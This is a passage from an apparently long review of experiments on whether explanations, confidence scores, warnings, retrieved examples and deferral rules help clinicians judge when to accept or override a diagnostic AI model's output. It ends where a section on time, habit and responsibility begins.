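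The result is about 80.4% with the diagnosis alone [(77.1 − 0.19 × 63.0) / 0.81] and about 82.2% with the explanation [(79.5 − 0.19 × 67.9) / 0.81].

Agreement therefore rose by about 2 points when the model was right and 5 when it was wrong. d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 0.5 in both rounds. The explanations seem to have made dermatologists a little more willing to agree with the model but no better at choosing when to. Because the model was right four times in five, the extra agreement still raised their accuracy by a fraction of a point. By the team-accuracy formula, the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy if the model were right less than about 73% of the time. That threshold is rough because the change in agreement when the model was wrong is so uncertain.

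Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with an improved model while tracking the participants' eyes. Seventy-six dermatologists judged 16 images with the model's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with both the diagnosis and the explanation. This time balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). It rose from 77.8% to 81.0% among the 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam, and from 84.0% to 86.3% among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker, though the gain in the smaller group was not significant on its own. The study had no unaided round, so it could not measure how much the model's diagnosis helped.

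### Why one study found a gain and the other did not

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the different results. Participants in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, which may have distracted them. The 2025 model was more accurate (86.5% on its internal test images). Participants in 2025 saw only the explanation the model was most confident about, while those in 2024 saw all of them, including doubtful ones. All three reasons are plausible, but neither study varied any of these factors, so the data cannot show which one mattered.

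The difference may be due to chance. The reported p-values imply a 95% interval for the gain from explanations of about −1 to +3 points in the 2024 study and about +0.6 to +5 points in the 2025 study, so a true gain of 2 points would fit both. The studies also aren't fully independent, because many of the dermatologists credited as participants in 2025 are also credited in 2024.

Both results are limited because the rounds came in a fixed order, with explanations always last. Some of the 2.8-point gain in 2025 could therefore come from practice. Chanda and colleagues respond by citing research showing that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular lesions. But dermatologists who have already seen the model's diagnoses for 16 lesions may also be more willing to follow them the second time,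 with or without explanations.

A fixed order can also hide a benefit of explanations. In the first round of the 2024 study, participants had to choose features from the same list the model used and mark them on the image, which took up to half an hour. By the third round, they may have been bored or already have learned from this exercise what the explanations could have taught them. A crossover design, in which half the participants see explanations first, would have avoided most of these problems.

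Eye tracking gives some idea of how the dermatologists used the explanations. With the diagnosis alone, their eyes paused on the screen an average of 14.2 times when they agreed with the model and 19.6 times when they disagreed. In the second round, which added explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7, as expected with more to look at. Disagreement added five to six pauses in both rounds, so explanations did not noticeably change how much extra attention the dermatologists gave cases where they disagreed with the model. When the model was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference in pauses between the two rounds.

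### Brain scans and faces

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and heat maps. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding heat maps produced no significant further gain. The neurosurgeons again went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could account for the extra 0.8 points.

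The heat maps seem to have changed very few of the neurosurgeons' answers. Thirty-five people reading 25 scans make 875 readings, so a net gain of 0.8% is 7 readings. According to the review, 31% of the changes that the heat maps prompted were incorrect. If every change either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, a net gain of 7 requires about 18 changes (about 12 corrections and 6 new errors), or about one reading in 50.

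Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided the problem of order by using separate groups. They recruited 31 medical geneticists, who often recognise rare syndromes partly from a patient's face. Eighteen saw a model's predictions with probabilities. The other 13 also saw heat maps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth each contributed. Each geneticist judged 18 photographs of children, choosing one of five syndromes or "unaffected", first alone and then with the model's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on a third of them.

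| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Model wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |

*Change in geneticists' accuracy after they saw the model's output, in percentage points, from Sümer and colleagues.*

Geneticists who saw explanations gained slightly less accuracy overall than those who didn't. When the model was wrong, both groups lost about a fifth of their accuracy, so the explanations did not visibly protect them. But the groups were small, and the standard deviations that Sümer and colleagues report imply a 95% interval of roughly −12 to +7 points for the overall difference, so explanations could have either a useful benefit or do considerable harm.

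The explanations may have made the geneticists warier without improving their answers. When the model was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 on a five-point scale in the group with explanations and by 0.06 in the group that saw only the prediction. A photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome shows how this can happen. The model gave an 89.5% probability of a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, but the heat map highlighted the eyebrows, which have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. A specialist on the team thought that many clinicians might not know this sign, and that the highlighting might have made them doubt the correct diagnosis. The group that saw the heat map was less confident in its answers for this child, but its accuracy fell further than the other group's.

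### Readers who respond differently

An average effect can be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment with correct advice on chest X-rays, visual explanations helped non-radiologist physicians but had no significant benefit for radiologists. This makes sense if marking an area helps mainly by showing readers where to look, since radiologists are more likely to find the abnormality themselves.

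The 2024 melanoma study suggests the opposite. Participants who did research on dermoscopy, the examination of magnified skin, gained more from explanations than others. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the model's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Chanda and colleagues think their explanations favour people who already know the descriptive vocabulary. Anyone can use a box around a shadow, but a clinician who has never learned to identify "pseudopods" at the edge of a mole can't check whether the model is right about them.

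The correlation with experience was weak (0.2) and was absent in the eye-tracking study. That study measured years of work as a dermatologist instead of familiarity with dermoscopy, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The three experiments suggest that a hospital can't assume explanations will help either its least or its most experienced staff. Who benefits may depend on whether the explanation supplies knowledge the reader lacks or requires prior knowledge.

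*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, examines this variation clinician by clinician. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images by eye, an unfamiliar task because current practice relies on measurements. Each judged 65 images in each of three stages: alone, with the model's estimate, and with both the estimate and an explanation. The model compares parts of an image with parts of images from its training data. The explanation uses heat maps to show where the fetus resembles one of known age, for example 30 weeks.

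The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The second reduction, 1.4 days, was not significant (p = 0.6). However, Nicolson and colleagues used a test that treats the same ten clinicians at two stages as two separate groups, which makes a real effect harder to detect. On that analysis, the explanations could have done anything from increasing the average error by about 4 days to reducing it by about 7.

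To measure how far the clinicians moved towards the model, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far a clinician moves from her first estimate toward the model's, from 0 if she ignores the model to 1 if she adopts its estimate. A clinician who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has a weight of advice of 0.65. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, and this difference was again not significant.

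Individual clinicians differed much more than these averages suggest. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time, with and without explanations. Some clinicians became more accurate with explanations and others became less accurate. Neither age, clinical experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit.

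Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them had usually become more accurate (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). This is more encouraging than Kayser and colleagues' finding that readers gave their highest ranking to the kind of explanation that left them least accurate when the model was wrong. A hospital might therefore let each clinician try explanations and switch them off if they don't help. But Nicolson and colleagues' correlation comes from ten people and was one of many they examined. Sümer and colleagues found a similar but much weaker relation between how much geneticists' answers improved and how useful they rated the heat maps and region scores (correlations of about 0.15).

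The model's average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to adopt its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues defined under-reliance as not relying on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's, and over-reliance as relying on it when its estimate was worse. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. When the model is more accurate on average, as it was here, an explanation helps mainly by persuading doubtful clinicians to rely on it, and does harm by giving clinicians who would have followed the model something to disagree with.

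### What pooled evidence adds

Pooling many experiments could show whether the small gains are real. The largest such analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments, mostly outside medicine, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The melanoma and ultrasound results fit this pattern, because the models were more accurate than the clinicians and the teams' accuracy fell between the two.

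Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether human-AI combinations did better when the AI explained its outputs, and found no significant effect. This is weaker evidence than a null result from a single randomised experiment, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. But if explanations reliably added a large benefit across tasks, a collection of this size should have shown some sign of it.

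Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 how an average effect near zero can arise. Their participants answered the law school questions that Guo, Wu and colleagues later reanalysed. They also judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Here people and AI did achieve complementarity, but it came from the AI's answers and confidence scores, and explanations did not increase it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the 2024 melanoma study, agreement with the AI also rose on both right and wrong answers, although the rise on wrong answers could be chance.

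*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in which clinicians worked with AI. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case over to the other. These findings concern AI assistance as a whole, so they don't show what explanations contribute, but they suggest that it isn't unusual for teams to be less accurate than the model, as they were in the melanoma and ultrasound studies.

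Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 studies of explanations for medical images reports much more favourable results, but it cannot show how often explanations helped because it accepts two different baselines, clinicians without explanations and clinicians without any AI. Of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions directly, it classifies 23 as positive, 6 as mixed, 4 as showing no effect and 1 as negative. The 23 positive results include benefits that came from the model's output. One is the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, where the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points.

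Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 of the studies as having a low risk of bias. They rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk, and the median study had 10. Not all of the 8 are relevant to this question. Several measured only understanding, satisfaction or perceived usefulness. The one the review calls the most rigorous compared three kinds of explanation with one another, and its 118 participants were not medical experts.

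Three of the eight studies compared clinicians' accuracy with and without explanations of the same model's output, and none found a benefit. One is the neurosurgeon study. In the second, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer and became less accurate as the system showed them more detailed explanations. The third appears to be Sümer and colleagues' study of facial photographs. Ud Din and colleagues say it reported high satisfaction with heat maps, but the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' paper rated the heat maps' usefulness at −0.44 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, and more than a third gave them the lowest score.

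One of the studies with a higher risk of bias used a crossover design with 16 orthopaedists. Adding heat maps to the model's predictions did not improve the orthopaedists' accuracy, so the lack of benefit is not limited to studies with a fixed order.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases, counterfactuals and named medical concepts look more promising than heat maps. Some of their evidence supports this. In one study of 16 readers, seeing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a prostate MRI study, heat maps did not help ten radiologists find lesions. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with an interactive explanation based on medical concepts.

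Other results are less favourable to this ranking. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant gain from comparisons with earlier cases. In the ChestAId experiment, physicians given correct advice were less accurate with prototypes than with boxes. Both the null result of 2024 and the positive result of 2025 came from explanations based on named features. The argument for similar cases and counterfactuals also rests partly on the experiment with non-experts, who rated counterfactuals higher for trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heat map. Those ratings don't show that counterfactuals would help clinicians diagnose more accurately.

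### The results side by side

The table also includes the experiment, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, in which heat maps helped Senoner and colleagues' radiologists find lung lesions.

| Study | Readers | Arms compared | Gain over output alone | Did the team beat the model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians in dermatology | Diagnosis, then diagnosis with named features; same readers | +0.9 points, not significant | No: 73.2% against 81% |
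| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Diagnosis, then diagnosis with named features; same readers | +2.8 points | No: 82.7% against 86.5% |
| Neurosurgeons, in Ud Din and colleagues | 35 neurosurgeons | Prediction, then prediction with heat map; same readers | +0.8 points, not significant | – |
| Sümer and colleagues | 31 medical geneticists | Prediction, or prediction with heat map and region scores; separate groups | −2.5 points | – |
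| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians in obstetric ultrasound | Estimate, then estimate with similar cases; same readers | Error 1.4 days smaller, not significant | No: 14.3 days against 9.4 |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists and other physicians | Correct advice with or without a visual explanation | Gain for other physicians; none significant for radiologists | Impossible, as the advice was always correct |
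| Senoner and colleagues | Radiologists | Output, or output with heat map | +4.7 points | – |

*A dash means that the source named in the text gives no figure. The 2025 model's 86.5% comes from its whole internal test set, from which Chanda and colleagues drew the images they showed to dermatologists.*

The differences range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 4.7, and most studies are too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Jabbour and colleagues' gain of 1.5 points from heat maps with accurate models is within this range. Results vary more in the language-model experiments. At the extremes, Xu and colleagues' physicians did 8.1 points worse with text explanations, and Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists did 7.2 points better with step-by-step reasoning, though they also had a more accurate model.

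These results fit an average gain of one or two points when the model is good, though in the studies with a fixed order, practice could account for some or all of the gain. They also suggest that specialists don't generally need an explanation to benefit from a model. The model's output alone improved dermatologists' accuracy by 6.1 points and neurosurgeons' by 5.2, and it reduced the error in estimating fetal age by a third. In every study that measured the effects of output and explanation separately, the explanation added much less than the output had.

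No team in the table is known to have beaten its model. In the three studies where the comparison is possible, the model's answers were more accurate than the clinicians' own, but the clinicians often rejected them. Dermatologists in the 2024 study would have scored nearly 9 points higher than they did in the second round if they had copied the model. Any display that made the clinicians follow the model more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, even one with no information in it, like the random highlights in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. None of the three studies had an arm with a meaningless explanation, so a gain of a few points, though it matters for patients, isn't evidence that explanations improved the clinicians' judgement.

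The benefit also may not last when the model is used on different patients. The 2025 melanoma model was 86.5% accurate on new images from its usual sources and 76.9% accurate on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data. If dermatologists at that clinic responded to explanations as dermatologists in the 2024 study seem to have, the benefit would shrink to about a quarter of a percentage point. Chanda and colleagues showed dermatologists only images from the usual sources, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the others.

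## What else helps clinicians know when to override a model?

Instead of explaining a model's output, developers can show clinicians how confident the model is or how often it was right on similar patients. They can also make clinicians think before accepting an output, warn them that the model makes mistakes, or let software decide which cases clinicians see. A good aid would lead clinicians to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Researchers have mostly tested these aids on students and online volunteers, so the few results from clinicians deserve more weight than their number suggests.

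### Confidence scores

Clinicians can use a model's confidence score to decide which outputs to doubt. Chapagai and colleagues' test offers some support for this, since confidence separated right flags from wrong ones better than heat maps did. But clinicians also have to use the score well.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on university students with science and engineering backgrounds. In one experiment, 100 students each solved ten hard visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Twenty worked alone. The other 80 saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the AI's probability for every possible answer. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

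When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the correct answer 13 times out of 80 (16.2%), and students with probabilities 30 times out of 80 (37.5%). The difference across the four displays was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Students with probabilities also accepted the AI's right answers less often (75.8% against 84.2%), though this too could be chance. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% with every display. The first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and a revision in August 2026 dropped that title, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

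Two design details make the gap harder to interpret. The probabilities came from a different AI model than the written explanations, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes. The full list of probabilities also showed students the AI's second choice, which they could adopt if they doubted the first. This could explain how students with probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors when students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. A radiologist who sees only one diagnosis and its score would not have that help.

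The results were quite different in a second experiment, in which 80 students answered ten questions from the Law School Admission Test, again with an AI that was right on six.

| Display | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
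| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

*Students' answers to law school questions, from Cohen and colleagues.*

Here the probabilities seem only to have made students warier of the model's answers. They corrected more of the wrong answers but accepted fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so students could rarely tell from the probability that an answer was wrong.

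The language model's explanations helped with both right and wrong answers, which no explanation in the clinical experiments clearly did. A likely reason is that a law school question contains everything the reader needs to check the argument, as Fok and Weld's maze does. A written explanation of an X-ray is more like one of a visual puzzle, because the reader has to translate the words back into a picture and may not know what else could produce that picture. Cohen and colleagues also showed 27 students each layer of help in turn. The students' accuracy on visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. The clinical studies also found that explanations could raise confidence without improving accuracy.

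Other experiments suggest that a confidence score helps under certain conditions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants used an AI first without an aid and then with one. Those given confidence levels then followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, although practice may account for some of this improvement. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that showing people the model's uncertainty was not enough, even when the figure was accurate. The figure worked better as a frequency, such as "right in 7 of 10 cases like this", than as a percentage, such as "70%".

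The confidence score also has to be calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 70% are right about 70% of the time. In the user study *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, miscalibrated scores raised accuracy by only about 2%, compared with 18% to 23% (95% interval) for calibrated scores. Participants accepted wrong recommendations when the stated confidence was high and rejected right ones when it was low.

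Calibration can be one of the first things to deteriorate when a model is used at a new hospital, as the failed thresholds in Chapagai and colleagues' test suggest. Displaying the original scores may therefore mislead clinicians. Displaying the scores does not correct them, but the hospital can recalibrate them using its own labelled cases.

Clinicians may misjudge even an accurate signal. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which 372 Danish primary care physicians judged patients with possible urinary infections. The physicians ignored the fact that positive and negative AI results were not equally informative. When they saw the AI's result alongside another signal that added nothing new, they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence. Both mistakes led them to prescribe more antibiotics. A radiologist could similarly double-count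 a confidence score and a heat map, which often present the same evidence.

### The model's record on similar patients

A model's record on earlier cases can reveal errors the model makes with high confidence, because the record comes from outside the computation that produces its output and confidence.

In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues built such a display for an AI that predicts whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. They trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would be wrong. Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar people, and the display shows the AI's accuracy for that group, for example 82.5%. A hospital's version might show a doctor that a pneumonia model was right for 14 of the last 20 patients over 80.

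The participants were 272 American adults recruited online, who each judged 40 people's incomes. Those without an AI were 78.0% accurate. Accuracy was 79.0% when participants saw the AI's prediction, 79.6% when they were also told that the AI was right 80% of the time, 81.5% when also told its accuracy on similar people, and 82.5% when also told its confidence.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents these results to physicians as a case for local reliability figures. It concludes that overall accuracy did not help, that local accuracy did, and that local accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original report supports the first conclusion but gives weaker support for the other two. Confidence scores helped at least as much as local accuracy. The significant gains were relative to the group without an AI, which Behzad and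 colleagues recruited separately rather than by random assignment. Local accuracy added 2.5 points over the prediction alone, which could be chance given the reported standard errors of about 1.7 points.

The results are even less favourable for confident errors. Behzad and colleagues selected the AI's eight wrong predictions so that four had appropriately low figures and four had misleadingly high ones. People shown either confidence scores or local accuracy followed the first four less often, and the last four more often, than people who saw only the prediction. Those shown local accuracy followed the confident errors slightly less often than those shown confidence scores, but the difference was not significant. The net effect of either display on over-reliance therefore depends on how often the figure is misleading, which the researchers had set at half of all errors.

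In a hospital, this would depend on whose patients the figure describes. Local accuracy calculated at the hospital that supplied the training data would be as misleading elsewhere as an uncorrected confidence score. If the new hospital calculates it from its own patients, a low figure reveals the kind of systematic failure that clinicians tend to miss. But a precise figure requires many confirmed diagnoses. If the model was right in 14 of 20 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If it was right in 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%, but a small hospital may wait years for 200 similar patients.

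### Making the clinician think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a model's output. For example, the software may hide the output until the clinician has entered her own diagnosis, or make her wait before she can accept the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such steps can reduce over-reliance on AI.

In a later study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), three interventions meant to improve people's reliance on a language model's advice reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Presumably, participants also rejected more good advice. The 400 online participants answered law school questions and estimated quantities from images, both before and after receiving the advice with one of the interventions. In some contexts, they became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to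 rely on the advice.

This is expected if forcing makes people more careful without giving them new information. It would help a doctor who could have recognised the error by looking properly, but not one who cannot tell pneumonia from a partly collapsed lung, however long the software makes her wait. Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment did not settle whether answering first helps physicians.

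Forcing functions have one advantage at a new hospital because they contain no information about the model that could go out of date. But they depend on the clinician's own skill, which may also suffer if the patients or images are unfamiliar to her.

### Images for the clinician to match

Two-factor retrieval, which researchers have tested on physicians, is a more focused way to make clinicians check a model's output. When the model suggests a diagnosis, the software shows four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of it, and the physician compares them with her patient's X-ray. If the model has wrongly suggested a collapsed lung, the four examples should look different from the patient's X-ray. The software chooses the examples by diagnosis alone, not to show what the model used, so they cannot be an unfaithful explanation of the model.

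*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from other specialties. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 options. They had no help with three of the X-rays. For the others, they saw a real network's diagnosis, either alone, with a heat map, or with the four examples. The network was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

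| Help | Accuracy when the network was right | Accuracy when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four examples | 69% | 27% |

*Physicians' accuracy, from Solomon and colleagues.*

The examples may have helped physicians accept right diagnoses but did not help them correct wrong ones. Even the 5-point gain is uncertain, because each figure in the table has a margin of error of more than 10 points. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with examples, but that figure covers only the films the network got right. Weighting the two columns gives an overall accuracy of about 55%, compared with 52% for the diagnosis alone and 67% for the network.

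When the network's diagnosis was wrong, physicians were no less accurate than they were without help. Solomon and colleagues interpret this as physicians falling back on their own expertise, yet they also write that physicians trusted the AI too much. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy figures don't show which interpretation is right. Physicians without help were right on only 24% of the films the network got wrong, so most of those who adopted its wrong answer would have been wrong anyway.

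The most promising result came when physicians had little confidence in their own diagnosis. They were right about 30% of the time with the examples, 15% with the network's diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. These percentages are based on few answers, because each kind of help had 207 readings and only some of those were at low confidence. They also combine films the network got right with films it got wrong, so they don't show that examples help an unsure physician resist bad advice.

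Confirmed examples should remain useful at a new hospital better than confidence scores do, because their diagnoses, such as a collapsed lung, are still correct there. They may become less useful if the new hospital's equipment makes every film look different from the examples, and the hospital could then replace them with its own.

### Warnings

The simplest aid is a one-sentence warning that the model makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with lay people, who played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. They classified pictures of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each picture and was always wrong about one type, which made up 10 of the 60 pictures.

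In the first experiment, 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On pictures the AI got wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. Only the difference between the first and third groups was significant, and only in the second half of those pictures. In the second experiment, with 198 online participants, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on pictures the AI got wrong from about 30% to 17%.

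Participants in both experiments classified the other pictures about equally well with or without a warning, so over-reliance fell without a visible rise in under-reliance. But suspicion did almost no harm in this task because anyone who distrusted a recommendation could look at the cells and see the answer. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of a model's reading of a faint shadow can't check it so easily, and may discard good advice.

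The third experiment, with 243 people, casts doubt on the benefit of a general warning even for easy tasks. On the pictures that the AI got wrong, participants who had received the warning made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not and only 4% for a group that worked without the AI. Those who used the AI followed some of its mistakes even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong. More than 80% of them reported afterwards that they had noticed mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

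The AI's influence also lasted after Vicente and Matute switched it off. On new pictures of the same type, people who had used the AI without a warning made errors 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings protect people from acquiring the AI's bias, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the group without AI. But the warned group also did not differ significantly from the unwarned group, so the protection is uncertain.

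A general warning that a model can be wrong applies at any hospital, but it doesn't help clinicians identify which outputs to doubt. A warning that includes an error rate can become inaccurate. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 40% at a new hospital, a warning that 20% of its outputs are wrong makes the model seem more reliable than it is.

### Letting software choose the cases

If clinicians find it hard to decide when to override a model, software could make that decision for them. A deferral system accepts the model's output in some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images published in 2023, learns which model scores to accept from past cases that include the model's score, a clinician's reading and a known diagnosis. In an invented example, the model is right on 97% of films with scores above 0.95 and radiologists are right on 92% of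 them, so the system accepts the model's output. On films with middling scores, the model is right on 60% and radiologists on 80%, so the radiologist decides.

Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a similar rule would have been on their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its probability was much higher than that of the next most likely answer, and otherwise kept the answer of the student who had seen the AI's probabilities. Its accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students and 60% for the AI alone.

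The rule would have improved overall accuracy by keeping more of the AI's right answers. It would have kept 95.0% of them, compared with the students' 75.8%, which raises accuracy by 11.5 points. But it would have corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, 31.2% compared with 37.5%, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Cohen and colleagues applied the rule to answers they had already collected, without testing it on a new group, and they present it only as a benchmark.

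Of these aids, a deferral system could fail worst at a new hospital, because it relies on the model's confidence and removes the person who might have noticed a problem. The radiologist would never see the X-ray of the man with clear lungs, which the model scored "pneumonia, 96%". Missed disease could be as serious, since a system that automatically cleared films with low scores might send home many of the patients whose fluid in the lungs Chapagai and colleagues' network missed at Stanford. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confidently wrong, and suggest that explanations may be useful for those errors. They also point out that a deferral rule need not take decisions away from people, since clinicians could use the same probabilities to decide which outputs need a closer look.

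### Evidence from outcomes

All of these aids are meant to help before the clinician knows whether the model was right. Clinicians may keep trusting a bad model even after seeing how its patients fared. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. An AI system classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians gave the treatment to one patient after another and saw the results. Both groups of patients responded equally well, which showed that the classification was wrong, but most of the physicians still trusted it.

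This result matters more than those from the warning experiments because the participants were practising doctors and had the evidence they needed. Learning from outcomes may be so hard because no single patient's outcome contradicts the model. If half of the patients in each group recover, every recovery in the "highly sensitive" group seems to confirm the label, and so does every failure to recover in the other group. A doctor can see the mistake only by comparing the two groups' recovery rates.

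On a ward, she would have to keep that count over months, for patients who often leave before anyone knows the outcome. Software could keep the count and display the two rates side by side. This is a better argument for local reliability figures than the income experiment provides. But the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study also had good evidence in front of them, so a hospital should not assume that doctors would act on a table.

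## Do the experiments predict what happens in clinical practice?

In the experiments described so far, clinicians judged stored images, past records or written cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Clinical practice differs from these experiments in how often the model is wrong, how much time clinicians have, what else they can find out about the patient, how long they have used the model, and who is held responsible for a mistake. Each difference could make explanations more or less useful than the experiments suggest.

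### When errors are rare

Kayser and colleagues showed their readers 80 images, and the model was wrong on 24 of them (30%). A good model in routine use might be wrong for 3% of patients. Researchers have a practical reason to raise the error rate, because at 3% a reader would need to judge 800 images to see 24 errors.

When errors are rare, an odd-looking explanation is less likely to mean that the output is wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that heat maps look odd for 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, and that the radiologist takes a second look whenever a map looks odd. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she sees 180 odd maps on wrong outputs and 140 on right ones, so more than half of her second looks uncover an error. If only 30 are wrong, she sees 18 odd maps on wrong outputs and 194 on right ones, so about one second look in 12 uncovers an error. She then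 has much less reason to keep checking the maps, even though they are as good as before.

Signal detection theory shows how far this could change her behaviour. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, and put credibility on a scale where wrong outputs average 0 and right ones average d′. On a yes-or-no question, if both kinds of mistake are equally costly, she gets the most answers right by rejecting any output whose credibility is below

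c = d′/2 + ln( p / (1 − p) ) / d′.

A clinician with a d′ of 1.1 would catch about 41% of wrong outputs when 30% are wrong, but fewer than 1% when 3% are wrong, although she can tell right from wrong equally well in both cases. If following a wrong output is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, *p* in the numerator becomes 10*p*, and she would catch 97% of wrong outputs at the higher error rate and 30% at the lower one.

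Real people seem to adjust much less than this. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, summarises an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which lay people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. They agreed with the model about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. A doctor who has watched a model be right hundreds of times in a row may respond more strongly than a lay person who reads a percentage. Either way, an experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong probably overstates how often clinicians would catch a good model's errors. By the team-accuracy formula, it may also understate the benefit of an explanation that mainly helps people accept correct advice.

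A new scanner could suddenly raise a model's error rate from 3% to 30% at a hospital that has used the model for a year. The experiments match the new error rate, but their readers, unlike the hospital's, have not spent a year learning that the model is nearly always right.

### Time, the patient, habit and responsibility

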